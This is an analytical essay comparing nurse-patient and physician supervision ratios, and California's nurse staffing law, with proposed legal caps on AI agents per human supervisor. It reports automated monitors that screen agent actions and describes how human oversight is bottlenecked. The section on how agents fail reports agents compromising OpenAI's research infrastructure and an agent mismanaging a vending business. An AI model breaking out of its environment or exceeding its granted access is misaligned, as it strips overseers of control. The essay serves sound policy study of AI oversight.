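# Supervision ratios in healthcare and the licensed professions as models for caps on AI agents per supervisor

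## What supervision ratios are, and why a cap on AI agents is being considered

Many states and countries limit by law how much work one qualified person may take charge of at a time. Some cap the number of patients a hospital may assign to a nurse, and some licensing laws cap the number of assistants or technicians a physician or pharmacist may supervise. Other professions set no number but hold a licensed person responsible for controlling the work. These rules are now relevant to artificial intelligence because one person can run several AI agents at once. An AI agent is a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction. An agents-per-supervisor cap would limit how many agents one named person may oversee at a time.

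### Three kinds of rule

A staffing ratio limits how many patients one worker, usually a nurse, may care for at a time. In the best-known example, California hospitals may assign no more than five patients to each licensed nurse on a general medical and surgical ward. The rule protects the time a nurse has for each patient. Over a twelve-hour shift, a nurse has at most 144 minutes per patient with five patients and 90 with eight, and writing notes and walking between rooms take up some of that time. Hospital researchers have studied at length whether having less time per patient leads to more deaths.

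A supervision ratio limits how many workers, or cases run by others, one licensed person may oversee at a time. Texas, with exceptions for some hospitals and underserved areas, lets one physician delegate prescribing to at most the equivalent of seven full-time physician assistants and advanced practice nurses. The limit protects the time the physician has for each of them, to read charts, answer questions and notice when someone is working beyond their ability. It can be higher than the limit on a ward nurse's patients without being laxer, because trained subordinates look after the patients and the physician only has to know how the work is going.

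Engineering requires supervisors to control the work but does not cap the number of people they supervise, so an engineer may have two junior staff or twenty. In the United States, a licensed engineer who seals the drawings for a bridge certifies that he or she had responsible charge of the design, which means having controlled and personally supervised the work. The seal identifies who is accountable if the bridge fails. However, an engineer can seal drawings that he or she has barely read. Supervision that exists on paper while the named person has little or no part in the work is nominal supervision.

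An agents-per-supervisor cap resembles a supervision ratio in form, since the agent does the work and a person oversees it. But it could serve any of the three purposes, and the purpose affects how high the cap should be. A legislature needs a low cap if it wants someone to read what each agent produces. If it only wants a person's name attached to each agent's work, it may need no cap, or a high one to keep the name from becoming a formality.

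### How many agents people now oversee

Companies were discussing the ratio of agents to people before lawmakers had much reason to. Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), published in April and based partly on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries, proposed a new management metric called the "human-agent ratio". Managers would use it to decide how many agents a role or task needs and how many people it takes to guide them. According to the report, having too few agents per person wastes capacity, while having too many leaves people unable to exercise judgment and exposes the company to business risk and staff burnout. Microsoft, which sells agents, treats the right ratio as specific to the task. In the same survey, 36% of leaders and 21% of employees expected managing agents to become part of their job or their team's work within five years.

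By the summer of 2026 the companies that build the most capable models had gone well beyond that forecast. In September 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a post that included the oversight of agents among three things the company began to measure publicly. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models* (Soni, 2026) reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's main internal platform. Inc. Russia, a business news site, puts Anthropic's staff at somewhat over 3,500, which would make eight or nine running agents for every employee. That average is rough because it compares an August count of agents with an October count of staff, leaves out any agents on other platforms, and doesn't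 show how unevenly people use them. Still, if employees had shared the agents equally and spent the whole day supervising them, each agent would have received less than an hour of human attention per working day.

Counting hours gives a different ratio. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August interactive agents worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. In OpenAI's research organisation, total agent runtime was below total human labour until June 2026. By mid-August, *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports, the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. A growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once, counting sub-agents started by other agents. Spending on agents gives some idea of how much researchers differ. The median researcher used more than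 $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000. A cap set near the average would therefore leave many people unaffected and restrict a few severely.

Employers have a reason to run several agents at once, because doing so can be productive. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an April 2026 demonstration in which Anthropic gave nine parallel agents an open-ended problem in AI safety research. The agents proposed hypotheses, ran experiments and shared results through a common forum. Over 800 cumulative hours, at a cost of roughly $18,000, they closed 97% of the performance gap on the task, while two human researchers closed 23% in a week. The comparison somewhat favors the agents, since two people work about 80 hours in a week, and it covers only one task, which Anthropic chose. Still,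 an employer who sees such a result will want to run nine agents, and probably more.

Human attention currently limits how many agents one person can supervise. Wilmers and colleagues, using Anthropic's own records, conclude that it has become the bottleneck for agent output. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents produce, and the whole week if that output doubled. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input. Employees have responded by building tools to watch their agents. According to Inc. Russia's account of the study, such "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions.

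These figures can support opposite conclusions about a legal cap. One is that a cap would add nothing, because agents stop when nobody answers them, so human attention is already a limit. The other is that this limit lasts only as long as agents have to ask permission, and employers will try to eliminate the waiting, most easily by letting agents continue without an answer. The second conclusion seems the better guide for a drafter, since the companies have already moved most checking of individual actions from people to software.

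Anthropic's figures show how far the activity of AI agents exceeds what people could check. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automated monitor examines every action before an agent carries it out. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or some 21,000. A separate system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, about 50 of which reach a person. Employees who direct the agents also see some of their work. But people could not take over the monitor's job, because checking a billion decisions at one second each would occupy about 1,700 people full-time for a month, nearly half of Anthropic's staff.

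*How to run a company when the AI agents vastly outnumber the humans* (Oreskovic, 2026) quotes Zach Maybury, chief technology officer of the betting company DraftKings, telling a conference in June 2026 that "We will never have enough humans to insert in all those loops". At the same event, Diya Jolly of the accounting software firm Xero drew a distinction more useful to lawmakers. She said that when an outcome is deterministic, a company can test the result against the right answer and let the agent work largely on its own, but that taking the human out is much harder when the decision involves judgment. If she is right, a single cap across all kinds of work would be too strict for deterministic tasks or too loose for those that involve judgment.

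The case for some human check on AI agents rests on how they fail. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic let Claude run a small office vending machine. The agent found suppliers and adjusted its stock sensibly, but it also sold metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked for them, and proposed to deliver goods in person wearing a blue blazer. With better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, the shop did much better in Anthropic's offices, but the same system then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*. Competent work on one task gave little warning of failure on the next, which makes it hard for a supervisor to know which work to check.

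The sums in that case were trivial, but they could be larger. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service on which it ran training. It then restored the service under heavy restrictions and paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI lists stronger containment and wider monitoring as remedies, but not a limit on agents per researcher. Such a limit might not have helped, because a cap addresses errors that an attentive person would have caught, and agents that break out of their environment may do so faster than anyone could follow.

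Another concern is that supervisors may gradually lose the skills they need. In Anthropic's research on its own engineers, some worried about losing technical depth and becoming less able to supervise Claude's output effectively. Supervisors still need to be able to step in, since more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours at OpenAI involved at least one human intervention.

### What the law now requires of human overseers

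The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets a general requirement for human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Those people must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies, guard against relying on it too readily, interpret its output correctly, override it, and stop it. The oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

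Article 14 sets no limit on how many systems one person may oversee. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a list, it requires at least two competent people to confirm a match separately before the system's user acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, border, migration or asylum authorities from this rule. The rule doesn't limit how many matches each person may confirm in a day. Article 14 is therefore structured most like the engineer's duty of control, but without the seal or the personal licence that an engineer can lose.

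The Act arguably forbids overload already. A person with fifty systems to watch can hardly monitor each of them properly, and an employer who assigns that load has arguably withheld the support that Article 26 requires. But a regulator would have to prove this case by case, and no figure tells employers in advance how many systems are too many.

The duty also covers fewer agents than one might expect. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most AI agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, or if its intended use falls in one of eight listed areas, including the administration of justice and access to education. An agent that decides who gets a university place would probably be high-risk, but the coding and research agents that Anthropic and OpenAI run by the thousand probably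 would not be, based on that work alone. Gardhouse and colleagues also find the Act's oversight provisions poorly suited to systems meant to operate largely independently of people.

Article 14 also does not bind anyone yet. Most high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but lawmakers postponed them, and the Council of the EU gave the delay final approval on 29 June 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the listed areas of use, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products.

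Some laws limit how many physical machines one person can operate at once. United States aviation rules, for instance, allow a pilot to fly only one small drone at a time without a waiver. Microsoft's human-agent ratio, by contrast, is advice to managers and is not legally binding.

### The choices a drafter faces

Anyone drafting a cap on agents per supervisor first needs evidence that more errors get through as each person takes on more agents. The company figures above measure load, delay and intervention, but not how many mistakes a supervisor misses with four agents compared with eight. Without that evidence, the number chosen for the cap is a guess, although legislatures have set ratios on incomplete evidence before and revised them later. How easily they can revise a ratio depends on the form of law. Victoria and Queensland wrote nurse ratios into law, while Wales and Scotland imposed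 duties to work out safe staffing levels.

The drafter then has to decide whom to count. Rules on physician assistants and pharmacy technicians already differ on this, and the question becomes harder when an agent can start other agents. A cap may also need a list of tasks the supervisor must perform. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older people, recognises an anesthesiologist as directing anesthesia in up to four operations at once only if the anesthesiologist performs certain tasks in each. Distance matters too, since the same ratio offers different protection depending on whether the supervisor is in the room, down the hall or on the telephone. Teaching hospitals also loosen supervision in stages as a resident shows competence.

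Enforcement rules are drafted last, but weak ones can undermine every earlier choice. A hospital inspector can count the nurses and beds on a ward. To check whether one person actually oversaw twelve agents on a given day, an inspector needs records of what that person looked at, and the law has to specify who keeps them.

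## Showing that load does harm: patients per nurse and patient deaths

Hospitals are a good place to test whether a heavier load does harm, because they record deaths reliably and a nurse's patients are easy to count. Registered nurses, who are trained and licensed, watch patients around the clock for signs that they are getting worse. A nurse with more patients would probably check each one less often or more hastily, and some patients would die who would otherwise have lived. Researchers have tested this prediction by comparing hospitals and, more recently, by comparing the same ward on well-staffed and badly staffed days.

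### Comparing hospitals

In *Hospital Nurse Staffing and Patient Mortality, Nurse Burnout, and Job Dissatisfaction* (2002), Aiken, Clarke and colleagues compared 168 Pennsylvania hospitals. They sent a questionnaire to half of the state's registered nurses and asked those who worked in hospitals how many patients they had looked after on their last shift. From 10,184 replies they calculated each hospital's average load, which ranged from about four to about eight patients per nurse. They then counted how many of the 232,342 general, orthopedic and vascular surgery patients in those hospitals died within 30 days of admission.

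Each additional patient per nurse was associated with 7% higher odds of death (95% confidence interval 3% to 12%), after adjusting for the patients' age, illnesses and type of surgery, and for each hospital's size, teaching role and technology. The odds of failure to rescue, meaning death after a complication that prompt care might have treated, such as shock or pneumonia, also rose by 7% for each additional patient. This measure reflects nursing more closely than overall deaths do, because a nurse can rarely change the disease that brought someone to hospital but can notice a complication early and call for help.

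An odds ratio of 1.07 means that each extra patient per nurse multiplies the odds of death by 1.07, so four extra patients multiply them by 1.07⁴, or 1.31. The odds of death are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The average death rate in the Pennsylvania study was 2%, which gives odds of 0.02 ÷ 0.98, or 0.0204. Four extra patients per nurse raise the odds to 0.0267, which corresponds to a death rate of 2.6%. A 31% rise in the odds therefore means about six more deaths per 1,000 surgical patients.

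Aiken and colleagues estimated five more deaths per 1,000 patients with eight patients per nurse than with four (confidence interval 2.4 to 7.6). This is a little lower than an estimate based on the 2% average death rate, because that average came mostly from hospitals with five or more patients per nurse. They estimated a rate nearer 1.7% with four patients per nurse. Among patients with complications, who are more likely to die, the difference was 18 per 1,000. The estimates are least certain for the heaviest workloads, because only 14 hospitals, with 4% of the patients, had eight or more patients per nurse.

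Twelve years later Aiken, Sloane and colleagues (2014), in *Nurse staffing and education and hospital mortality in nine European countries*, repeated the exercise with 422,730 surgical patients aged 50 or over in 300 hospitals. They found almost the same odds ratio, 1.068 per extra patient, but the agreement is less reassuring than it looks because the result depended on what they adjusted for. Spanish hospitals averaged 12.7 patients per nurse and lost 1.3% of their surgical patients, while Norwegian hospitals averaged 5.2 and lost 1.5%. Countries differ in too many ways for that comparison to mean much, so the researchers allowed for differences between countries. With only that allowance, they found no relationship between staffing and death (an odds ratio of 1.005). The 7% increase in the odds of death appeared once they also adjusted for patients, hospitals, the nurses' working environment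 and the nurses' education.

In Pennsylvania, adjustment instead lowered the odds ratio, from 1.14 to 1.07. A plausible explanation for the European pattern is that hospitals with more nurses take sicker patients, which hides the benefit of more nurses until researchers adjust for how ill the patients were. But the reliability of a result that appears only after adjustment depends on how good the adjustment is.

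The European study also suggests that mortality depends on nurses' education as well as their number. The researchers calculated that hospitals with six patients per nurse and 60% of nurses holding a bachelor's degree would have almost 30% lower mortality than hospitals with eight patients per nurse and 30% holding a degree. In this calculation, the smaller load alone lowers mortality by about 12%, and the better-educated staff alone lowers it by about 20%.

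Reviews of the wider literature find a similar but less consistent pattern. Bourgon Labelle, Audet and colleagues (2019), in *Are hospital nurse staffing practices associated with postoperative cardiac events and death?*, reviewed 44 studies of surgical patients, 39 of which compared hospitals or wards at a single point in time. Of the 16 that related staffing to death within 30 days, 11 found fewer deaths with better staffing. Of the 16 that looked at death before leaving hospital, only three found this, and another five had mixed results. The reviewers suggest that some nursing work, such as teaching patients self-care and planning their discharge, may matter only after patients go home. The 11 positive studies are also not all independent of one another. Aiken co-wrote at least six, and the reviewers acknowledge that some studies reused parts of larger projects also included in the review.

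### Other reasons why better-staffed hospitals might have fewer deaths

A hospital that can afford more nurses can probably also afford better equipment and more doctors, and any of these might save lives. Statistical controls for such differences are often crude. The Pennsylvania researchers classed a hospital as high-technology if it had facilities for open-heart surgery or major transplants, which is a weak indicator of how well it was run. Rubbo, Saville and colleagues (2023), in *Staffing levels and hospital mortality in England*, warn that studies of a single staff group might overestimate its effect. If hospitals that are short of nurses are usually short of doctors too, the effect of nurse staffing estimated in a study that counts only nurses will include harm caused by the shortage of doctors.

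Poor outcomes could also cause thin staffing, because a hospital with a bad record may struggle to recruit nurses. Aiken and colleagues conceded in 2002 that only data following hospitals over time could rule this out.

Acuity, meaning how ill patients are and so how much care they need, can distort the results in the other direction. Managers tend to put more nurses where patients are sickest, so good staffing and many deaths can occur together, which would make nurses appear less useful than they are. If managers do respond this way, the critics' point about acuity is a reason to think the true effect is larger than the measured one.

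Another criticism is that the staffing figures come from nurses' own answers. Only 52% of the nurses who received the Pennsylvania questionnaire returned it, and among the nine European countries the response rate was lowest in England, at under 40%. Exhausted nurses might be more likely to reply, or might remember their last shift as worse than it was. This is a serious problem for the Pennsylvania finding that each extra patient per nurse went with 23% higher odds of burnout, because the same questionnaire measured both workload and burnout. It is less serious for the findings on deaths, because the data on deaths came from hospital and state records, which the nurses' answers could not affect.

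### Following the same wards from day to day

Electronic staff rosters allowed a better comparison, between patients on the same ward at different staffing levels. A hospital's wealth, equipment and reputation hardly change from week to week, but the number of nurses on a ward changes daily as people fall ill or posts stay vacant. If patients who are there on short-staffed days die more often than the ward's other patients, fixed differences between hospitals cannot be the reason.

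Griffiths, Maruotti and colleagues (2018), in *Nurse staffing, nursing assistants and hospital mortality*, studied 138,133 patients on 32 general wards of a large hospital in the south of England over three years. They compared the hours of registered nursing available per patient each day with that ward's own average. In their first five days, patients typically had about two days of below-average staffing. Each such day raised the hazard of death, the rate at which patients died over time, by 3%. Each extra hour of registered nursing per patient lowered it by 3%, although the confidence interval for that figure reached zero.

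A rough conversion to patients per nurse allows comparison with the earlier studies. The wards averaged 4.75 hours of registered nursing per patient per day, equivalent to about five patients per nurse. A sixth patient would cut each patient's nursing time by about 47 minutes a day, or about two hours over the median stay of 2.7 days. At 3% for each hour lost, the hazard would rise by 6% or 7%. That is close to the figure from Pennsylvania, although the studies counted deaths differently and the match may be partly luck.

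Griffiths and colleagues also checked whether sicker patients explained the result. They adjusted for each patient's predicted risk of death and for a score based on vital signs at admission, and found that neither varied with staffing. Allowing for weekends, when other professions may also be short of staff, hardly changed the estimates. Influenza was no more common among patients who died after short-staffed days.

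Zaranko, Sanford and colleagues (2022), in *Nurse staffing and inpatient mortality in the English National Health Service*, followed 53 wards throughout 2017 in three hospitals run by one English trust, a public body that manages hospitals. They used rosters, rather than anyone's memory, to measure the share of planned nursing hours that staff actually worked, which managers know before any patient comes to harm. At least one patient died on 6.2% of the 19,287 ward-days. For the average ward, one more 12-hour shift by a registered nurse was associated with 9.6% lower odds of a death that day. The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from an 18% reduction to almost none.

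Zaranko and colleagues could not fully observe how ill patients were. They argue that this probably made them understate the effect, because managers would try hardest to fill shifts when patients were sickest. That is sensible, but it depends on how managers behave, and evidence from Japan suggests the opposite.

In *Hospital Nurse Understaffing and Patient Mortality, Readmission, and Length of Stay*, Morioka, Moriwaki and colleagues (2026) studied 77,289 admissions to 82 wards in nine hospitals. Patients on understaffed wards appear to have been sicker on arrival, since 20% came by ambulance, compared with 16% of the others. In the understaffed group, 3.3% died in hospital, compared with 2.5% of the others. When the researchers matched understaffed patients with similar patients who had adequate staffing, the rates were 3.1% and 2.8%, so differences between the patients accounted for more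 than half of the original gap. There were still 98 more deaths among the 28,846 understaffed patients than among their matches. On average, the understaffed patients had received only 28 fewer minutes of nursing per day.

The Japanese study averaged staffing over each patient's whole stay, rather than comparing strictly day by day, and classed a patient as understaffed if that average fell below the ward's median for the year. The average could therefore hide one badly staffed day among several well-staffed ones. The study also found no significant difference in deaths from understaffing on evening and night shifts. This is weak evidence that nurses matter less at night, because the staffing gap between the two groups was small. Before matching, it was about 11 minutes of nursing per patient at night, compared with 32 minutes during the day.

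Together these studies rule out the argument that well-staffed hospitals have fewer deaths simply because they are richer, and they measure staffing from rosters rather than nurses' recollections. They are weaker at ruling out causes that change from day to day. Doctors, for instance, may be scarce on the same days as nurses, and checking weekends only partly addresses this. Each English study comes from a single organisation, and Griffiths also took part in the Japanese and nine-country studies. Researchers cannot easily assign patients at random to overworked nurses, but evaluations of the ratio laws in California and Queensland can at least show what happens when staffing changes for a reason unrelated to the patients.

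### How a heavy load could lead to deaths

The main proposed explanation for how load could cause deaths is missed care, meaning needed nursing care that is left undone or delayed. A nurse with too many patients gives the urgent medicines and postpones other care, so it may take longer for anyone to notice that a patient's blood pressure is falling. Sermeus (2016), in *European Academy of Nursing Science 2016 Summer Conference*, reported that one in four nurses in the European survey said they had lacked time to monitor patients properly.

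Ball and Griffiths (2021), in *Consensus Development Project (CDP)*, summarise evidence linking higher patient loads to missed care, and missed care to deaths. In an English survey, nurses on wards with six or fewer patients per registered nurse had 66% lower odds of reporting missed care than those on wards with 11 or more. In the European data, researchers measured missed care with a list of 13 tasks, and each additional 10% of missed care was associated with a 16% higher risk of death after common surgery.

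The evidence for the second link is weaker because it comes from the same kind of comparison between hospitals as the original staffing studies. A badly managed hospital could have both more missed care and more deaths without one causing the other. *In‐hospital mortality as the side effect of missed care* presents the relationship between staffing and deaths as causal and ties it to missed care, but it covers only one Polish hospital, which is not enough to settle the question.

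Zaranko and colleagues describe a 2020 study by Smith and colleagues, which found that the number of registered nurses on duty, but not the number of assistants, affected how often staff failed to respond when the most acutely ill patients deteriorated. Griffiths and colleagues also found that the hazard of death was 5% higher for each day on which admissions per registered nurse were more than a quarter above the ward's average. A newly admitted patient needs an assessment and a care plan, which only a registered nurse can provide. A nurse may therefore have the same number of patients at noon and at six o'clock but a far heavier load in between, which a ratio that counts only the patients present does not reflect.

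### Registered nurses and assistants

Hospitals short of registered nurses often hire assistants, who need no licence and much less training. There is little evidence that this reduces patient deaths, although assistants could give nurses more time to watch patients by washing, feeding and moving them. In Pennsylvania, the number of patients per assistant was not related to deaths, and including it did not change the result for registered nurses. Zaranko and colleagues found no benefit from extra assistant hours in the English trust either.

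Griffiths and colleagues found that the hazard of death rose by 4% for each day on which a ward had fewer assistants than usual, but it also rose when a ward had more than usual. Managers may call in more assistants when patients need more help, which could explain the second increase, but the researchers found no sign of this in their measures of risk. They suggest instead that when a ward has many assistants, registered nurses spend less time with patients and have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong. If so, adding assistants could leave a nurse formally in charge of the same number of patients but knowing less about each of them.

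Experience and familiarity with the ward may also matter. Zaranko and colleagues estimated that an hour worked by one of the most senior nurses had about 2.2 times the effect of one worked by a nurse in the most junior registered grade. They found a significant benefit from nurses employed by the trust but not from agency nurses, and concluded that agency nurses are not effective substitutes. Their estimates don't justify so strong a conclusion. Each percentage point of planned hours worked reduced the odds of a death by an estimated 1.2% for a ward's regular nurses and 0.9% for agency nurses, and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely. The evidence that assistants cannot replace registered nurses is much stronger than the evidence on agency nurses.

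### Whether there is a safe number of patients

Most researchers who have looked for a patient load at which care becomes dangerous, which would help a legislature choose a ratio, have not found one. Aiken and colleagues found no evidence in 2002 that an extra patient did more harm at some staffing levels than at others. They wrote that their results did not show whether there was a maximum number of patients per nurse that hospitals should not exceed. Griffiths and colleagues found that the hazard of death fell steadily as registered nursing hours rose, with no level at which the benefit stopped. They added that English wards may have too few nurses to reach such a level, since an earlier analysis of North American studies had found that extra nurses helped less where staffing was already good.

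Zaranko and colleagues are a partial exception, because they found a significantly higher chance of a death only when a ward was at least 16 nursing hours below its plan, which is more than one nurse's shift. They call this consistent with a threshold, but their estimates rise at every step, from 4% higher odds at a shortfall of four hours or more to 9% at 12, 23% at 16 and 37% at 24. The jump between 12 and 16 hours suggests a threshold, but the two confidence intervals overlap widely, and a steady increase would look much the same in a sample of this size. Even if the threshold is real, it is a shortfall from what managers had planned, so a legislature could not use it to decide how many patients a nurse should have.

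Juvé-Udina, Adamuz and colleagues (2025), in *Association Between Nurse Staffing Coverage and Patient Outcomes*, do propose a threshold, 90% of the nursing hours that patients require. They estimated the hours required by each of 183,085 patients in eight Catalan hospitals and divided the hours available by that figure. Patients whose wards supplied more than 90% of the required hours had a 59% lower risk of dying in hospital. That is far larger than any effect described above, and there are reasons to distrust it. The researchers chose the 90% line by looking at where deaths and complications were lowest, then tested it on the same data. Also, a sicker patient requires more hours and so automatically has lower coverage than others on the same ward. The researchers list age and reason for admission among the factors they adjusted for, but not required hours. Part of the gap is therefore probably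 due only to very ill patients dying more often.

According to Ball and Griffiths, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which issues guidance to the English health service, recommended in 2014 that a ward with eight patients per registered nurse should trigger an urgent review. It also asked hospitals to flag any shift more than eight hours or 25% short of the registered nursing time that patients needed. The institute could not define a safe minimum with more certainty, partly because research on how to calculate staffing needs was limited. Ball and Griffiths point out that better outcomes often went with seven patients or fewer, so eight is a level of known risk and should not become a target.

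Without a threshold, the choice of ratio depends largely on cost. A ward with 24 patients needs three nurses if each has eight patients, four if each has six, and six if each has four. By the Pennsylvania estimates, going from eight patients per nurse to six would prevent 2.6 deaths per 1,000 surgical patients, and going from six to four would prevent another 2.3. The first change takes one more nurse on every shift and the second takes two, so each nurse added in the second change would prevent fewer than half as many deaths as the nurse added in the first.

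The English estimates, by contrast, imply that the second change should have roughly twice the benefit for twice the cost, if every hour of nursing lowers the hazard by the same proportion. This is because the second change adds two hours of care per patient per day and the first adds one. Neither study is enough to tell which reading is right, since the Pennsylvania data include few hospitals at the extremes and the English wards rarely strayed far from their usual staffing. On the first reading, a legislature would stop adding nurses where the next one saves too few lives for the money, but on the second the data show no such point.

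A drafter can use this kind of evidence to show that a cap is worth having and to estimate the benefit of a stricter one. Setting the number still requires deciding how much harm to accept at what cost, and the law should specify who decides.

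## Setting a fixed number: California's nurse-to-patient ratios

In 1999, California's legislature passed Assembly Bill 394 (AB 394), which required limits on the number of patients per nurse in hospitals but left the state's health department to set the numbers. Over the previous decade, insurers had pressed hospitals to cut costs, and some hospitals had replaced registered nurses with assistants. *Minimum Nurse Staffing Ratios in California Acute Care Hospitals* (Spetz, Seago and colleagues, 2000) describes how the Kaiser Permanente hospital group tried, without success, to cut registered nurses from more than 70% of its northern Californian nursing staff to 55%, and later to 30%. The California Nurses Association, a union, had campaigned for limits for years. Voters rejected one ballot measure in 1996, and Governor Pete Wilson vetoed a bill in the next legislative session.

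The first version of AB 394 listed the ratios, but an amendment in June 1999 removed them and required the department to set them after public consultation (Raja 2023, *How do hospitals respond to input regulation*). Hospital lobbyists had argued that staffing decisions were "too complex to be made by formula", according to California Healthline's *Nurse Staffing*. Even without the numbers, the bill passed the Senate by only 21 votes to 17, the Los Angeles Times (1999) reported. Governor Gray Davis signed it that October on condition that the department got at least another year. The department published draft ratios in January 2002 and final ones in July 2003. The first limits took effect on 1 January 2004, more than four years after the signing.

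### Choosing the numbers

The department had little research to go on. Spetz and colleagues, who wrote a report to help the department, found some evidence that more nursing was associated with better outcomes, but none specific enough to identify an ideal ratio. Hospitals with a reputation for high quality did not consistently have more nurses than others. The Pennsylvania study of nurse workloads and surgical deaths did not appear until 2002.

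The department therefore had to choose between proposals from interested parties. The Service Employees International Union (SEIU), which represents many kinds of hospital workers, wanted a limit of four patients per nurse on general medical and surgical wards, while the hospitals' association wanted ten. The table compares the main proposals, as Spetz and colleagues recorded them, with the limits in the regulation, *Nursing Service Staff* (2003).

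| Maximum patients per nurse | First version of AB 394 | SEIU | Hospitals' association | Rule in January 2004 | Final limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and surgical wards | 6 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 5 (from 2005) |
| Telemetry (continuous heart monitoring) | 4 | 3 | 10 | 5 | 4 (from 2008) |
| Step-down (between intensive and ordinary care) | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 (from 2008) |
| Children's wards | 3 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
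| Emergency, ordinary patients | none | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Women in active labour | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Intensive care | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The regulation also covers units that the table omits. Specialty wards, which treat one condition or group of patients, had a limit of five patients per nurse, which fell to four in 2008. The limit is six in the psychiatric units of general hospitals and two in recovery rooms. Each emergency patient with critical injuries must have their own registered nurse. After childbirth, a nurse may have up to four mothers with their babies but no more than eight people in total, so a nurse caring for twins must have fewer mothers.

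Removing the numbers from the bill delayed the nurses' side by several years but otherwise set them back little. By 2008 the limits for telemetry and step-down units matched those in the bill's first version, the limit for medical and surgical wards was stricter, and only the limit for children's wards was looser.

The cost of each proposal depended largely on existing staffing. On medical and surgical wards, the middle half of hospitals had between 4.7 and 7.2 patients per registered nurse. A limit of ten would have required more staff at 17% of hospitals according to state data, and at almost none according to the researchers' own survey. A limit of four would have required more staff at more than 80%. The limit of five was near the better-staffed end of existing practice, so most hospitals had to change, but a substantial minority had already shown that it was workable.

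Because the numbers were in a regulation, a new administration could try to change them without a legislative vote. In November 2004, seven weeks before the limit of five was due to take effect, the state issued an emergency amendment to the clause on medical and surgical wards. The California Nurses Association sued Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger, and a Sacramento court barred the state from enforcing the amendments. According to the history notes to the California Code of Regulations' *Nursing Service Staff*, the state readopted the amendments twice before they lapsed in 2005. The original text remained in force throughout.

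### Limits that apply at all times

The regulation limits how many patients a hospital may assign to a nurse "at any one time", and it forbids averaging over a ward, a shift or any longer period. A patient counts as assigned to the nurse responsible for that patient's care. Only nurses giving direct care count toward the ratio, so a charge nurse, who runs the ward during a shift, counts only while looking after patients.

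Meal breaks show how demanding this is. A ward with 20 patients needs four nurses. If one goes to lunch, the other three have nearly seven patients each and the ward is in breach. The regulation allows a charge nurse or manager who is competent on that ward to cover the break. The hospital needs either a charge nurse with time to relieve all four nurses in turn or a fifth nurse. A twenty-first patient would also require a fifth nurse, even if that patient needed little care.

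The ratios allow some flexibility. A nurse may help with another nurse's patient without that patient counting toward the first nurse's limit, provided the tasks are specific and limited in time. Up to half the nurses on most wards may be licensed vocational nurses, who work under supervision and can qualify with about a year's training. If an unpredictable emergency changes the number of patients, the hospital must show that it tried promptly to restore the required staffing. But hospitals cannot avoid a limit by renaming a ward, because the ratio depends on the kind of care the ward gives.

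The ratios are minimum staffing levels. Each hospital must also use a patient classification system, which scores patients' acuity to estimate how much nursing they need, and must add staff when the estimate exceeds what the ratio provides. That duty is much weaker than the ratio, because each hospital designs its own system and the state has given little guidance on what makes one valid. Nursing unions told Spetz and colleagues that hospitals built these systems to fit their budgets and often ignored the results. Raja found little sign that an earlier version of the duty, in force since 1996, had constrained hospitals' staffing.

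To make the duty harder to evade, the regulation requires a committee to review the system every year. At least half of the committee must be registered nurses who care for patients. For every shift, the hospital must also record the staff its system called for, the staff it provided and the difference. A separate record shows which nurse had which patients, and the hospital must keep it for at least a year. Without that record, an inspector who arrived a month later could not tell how many patients each nurse had.

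### How hospitals responded

Raja measured the effect of AB 394 with a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in a group affected by a rule with the change in an unaffected group. The affected hospitals were those whose medical and surgical wards had fewer nurses than the new minimum before it applied, and the comparison hospitals already met it. The main analysis covers 212 hospitals from 1996 to 2016.

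Nursing time at the affected hospitals rose by 58 minutes per patient per day after adjusting for how ill the patients were, and by 36 minutes without that adjustment. On a ward where each nurse has six patients and each patient gets four hours of nursing a day, either increase is equivalent to roughly one fewer patient per nurse. Raja also ran the same comparison on intensive care units, which had been limited to two patients per nurse since the 1970s and so should not have changed. Most outcomes there did not change, which makes it less likely that the affected hospitals were improving for other reasons.

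Registered nurses supplied about 39 minutes of the extra time, and vocational nurses, who are less qualified, supplied about 22. The average hourly pay of registered nurses at the affected hospitals fell by 3.3% relative to the other hospitals, which Raja attributes to the hiring of younger and more recently licensed nurses. These nurses were available because California was training many more of them, having added 26 nursing programmes between 2000 and 2007, an increase of a quarter. If experience matters as much as the English study of ward rosters suggested, an hour from these recruits was probably worth less at first than an hour from the nurses already there.

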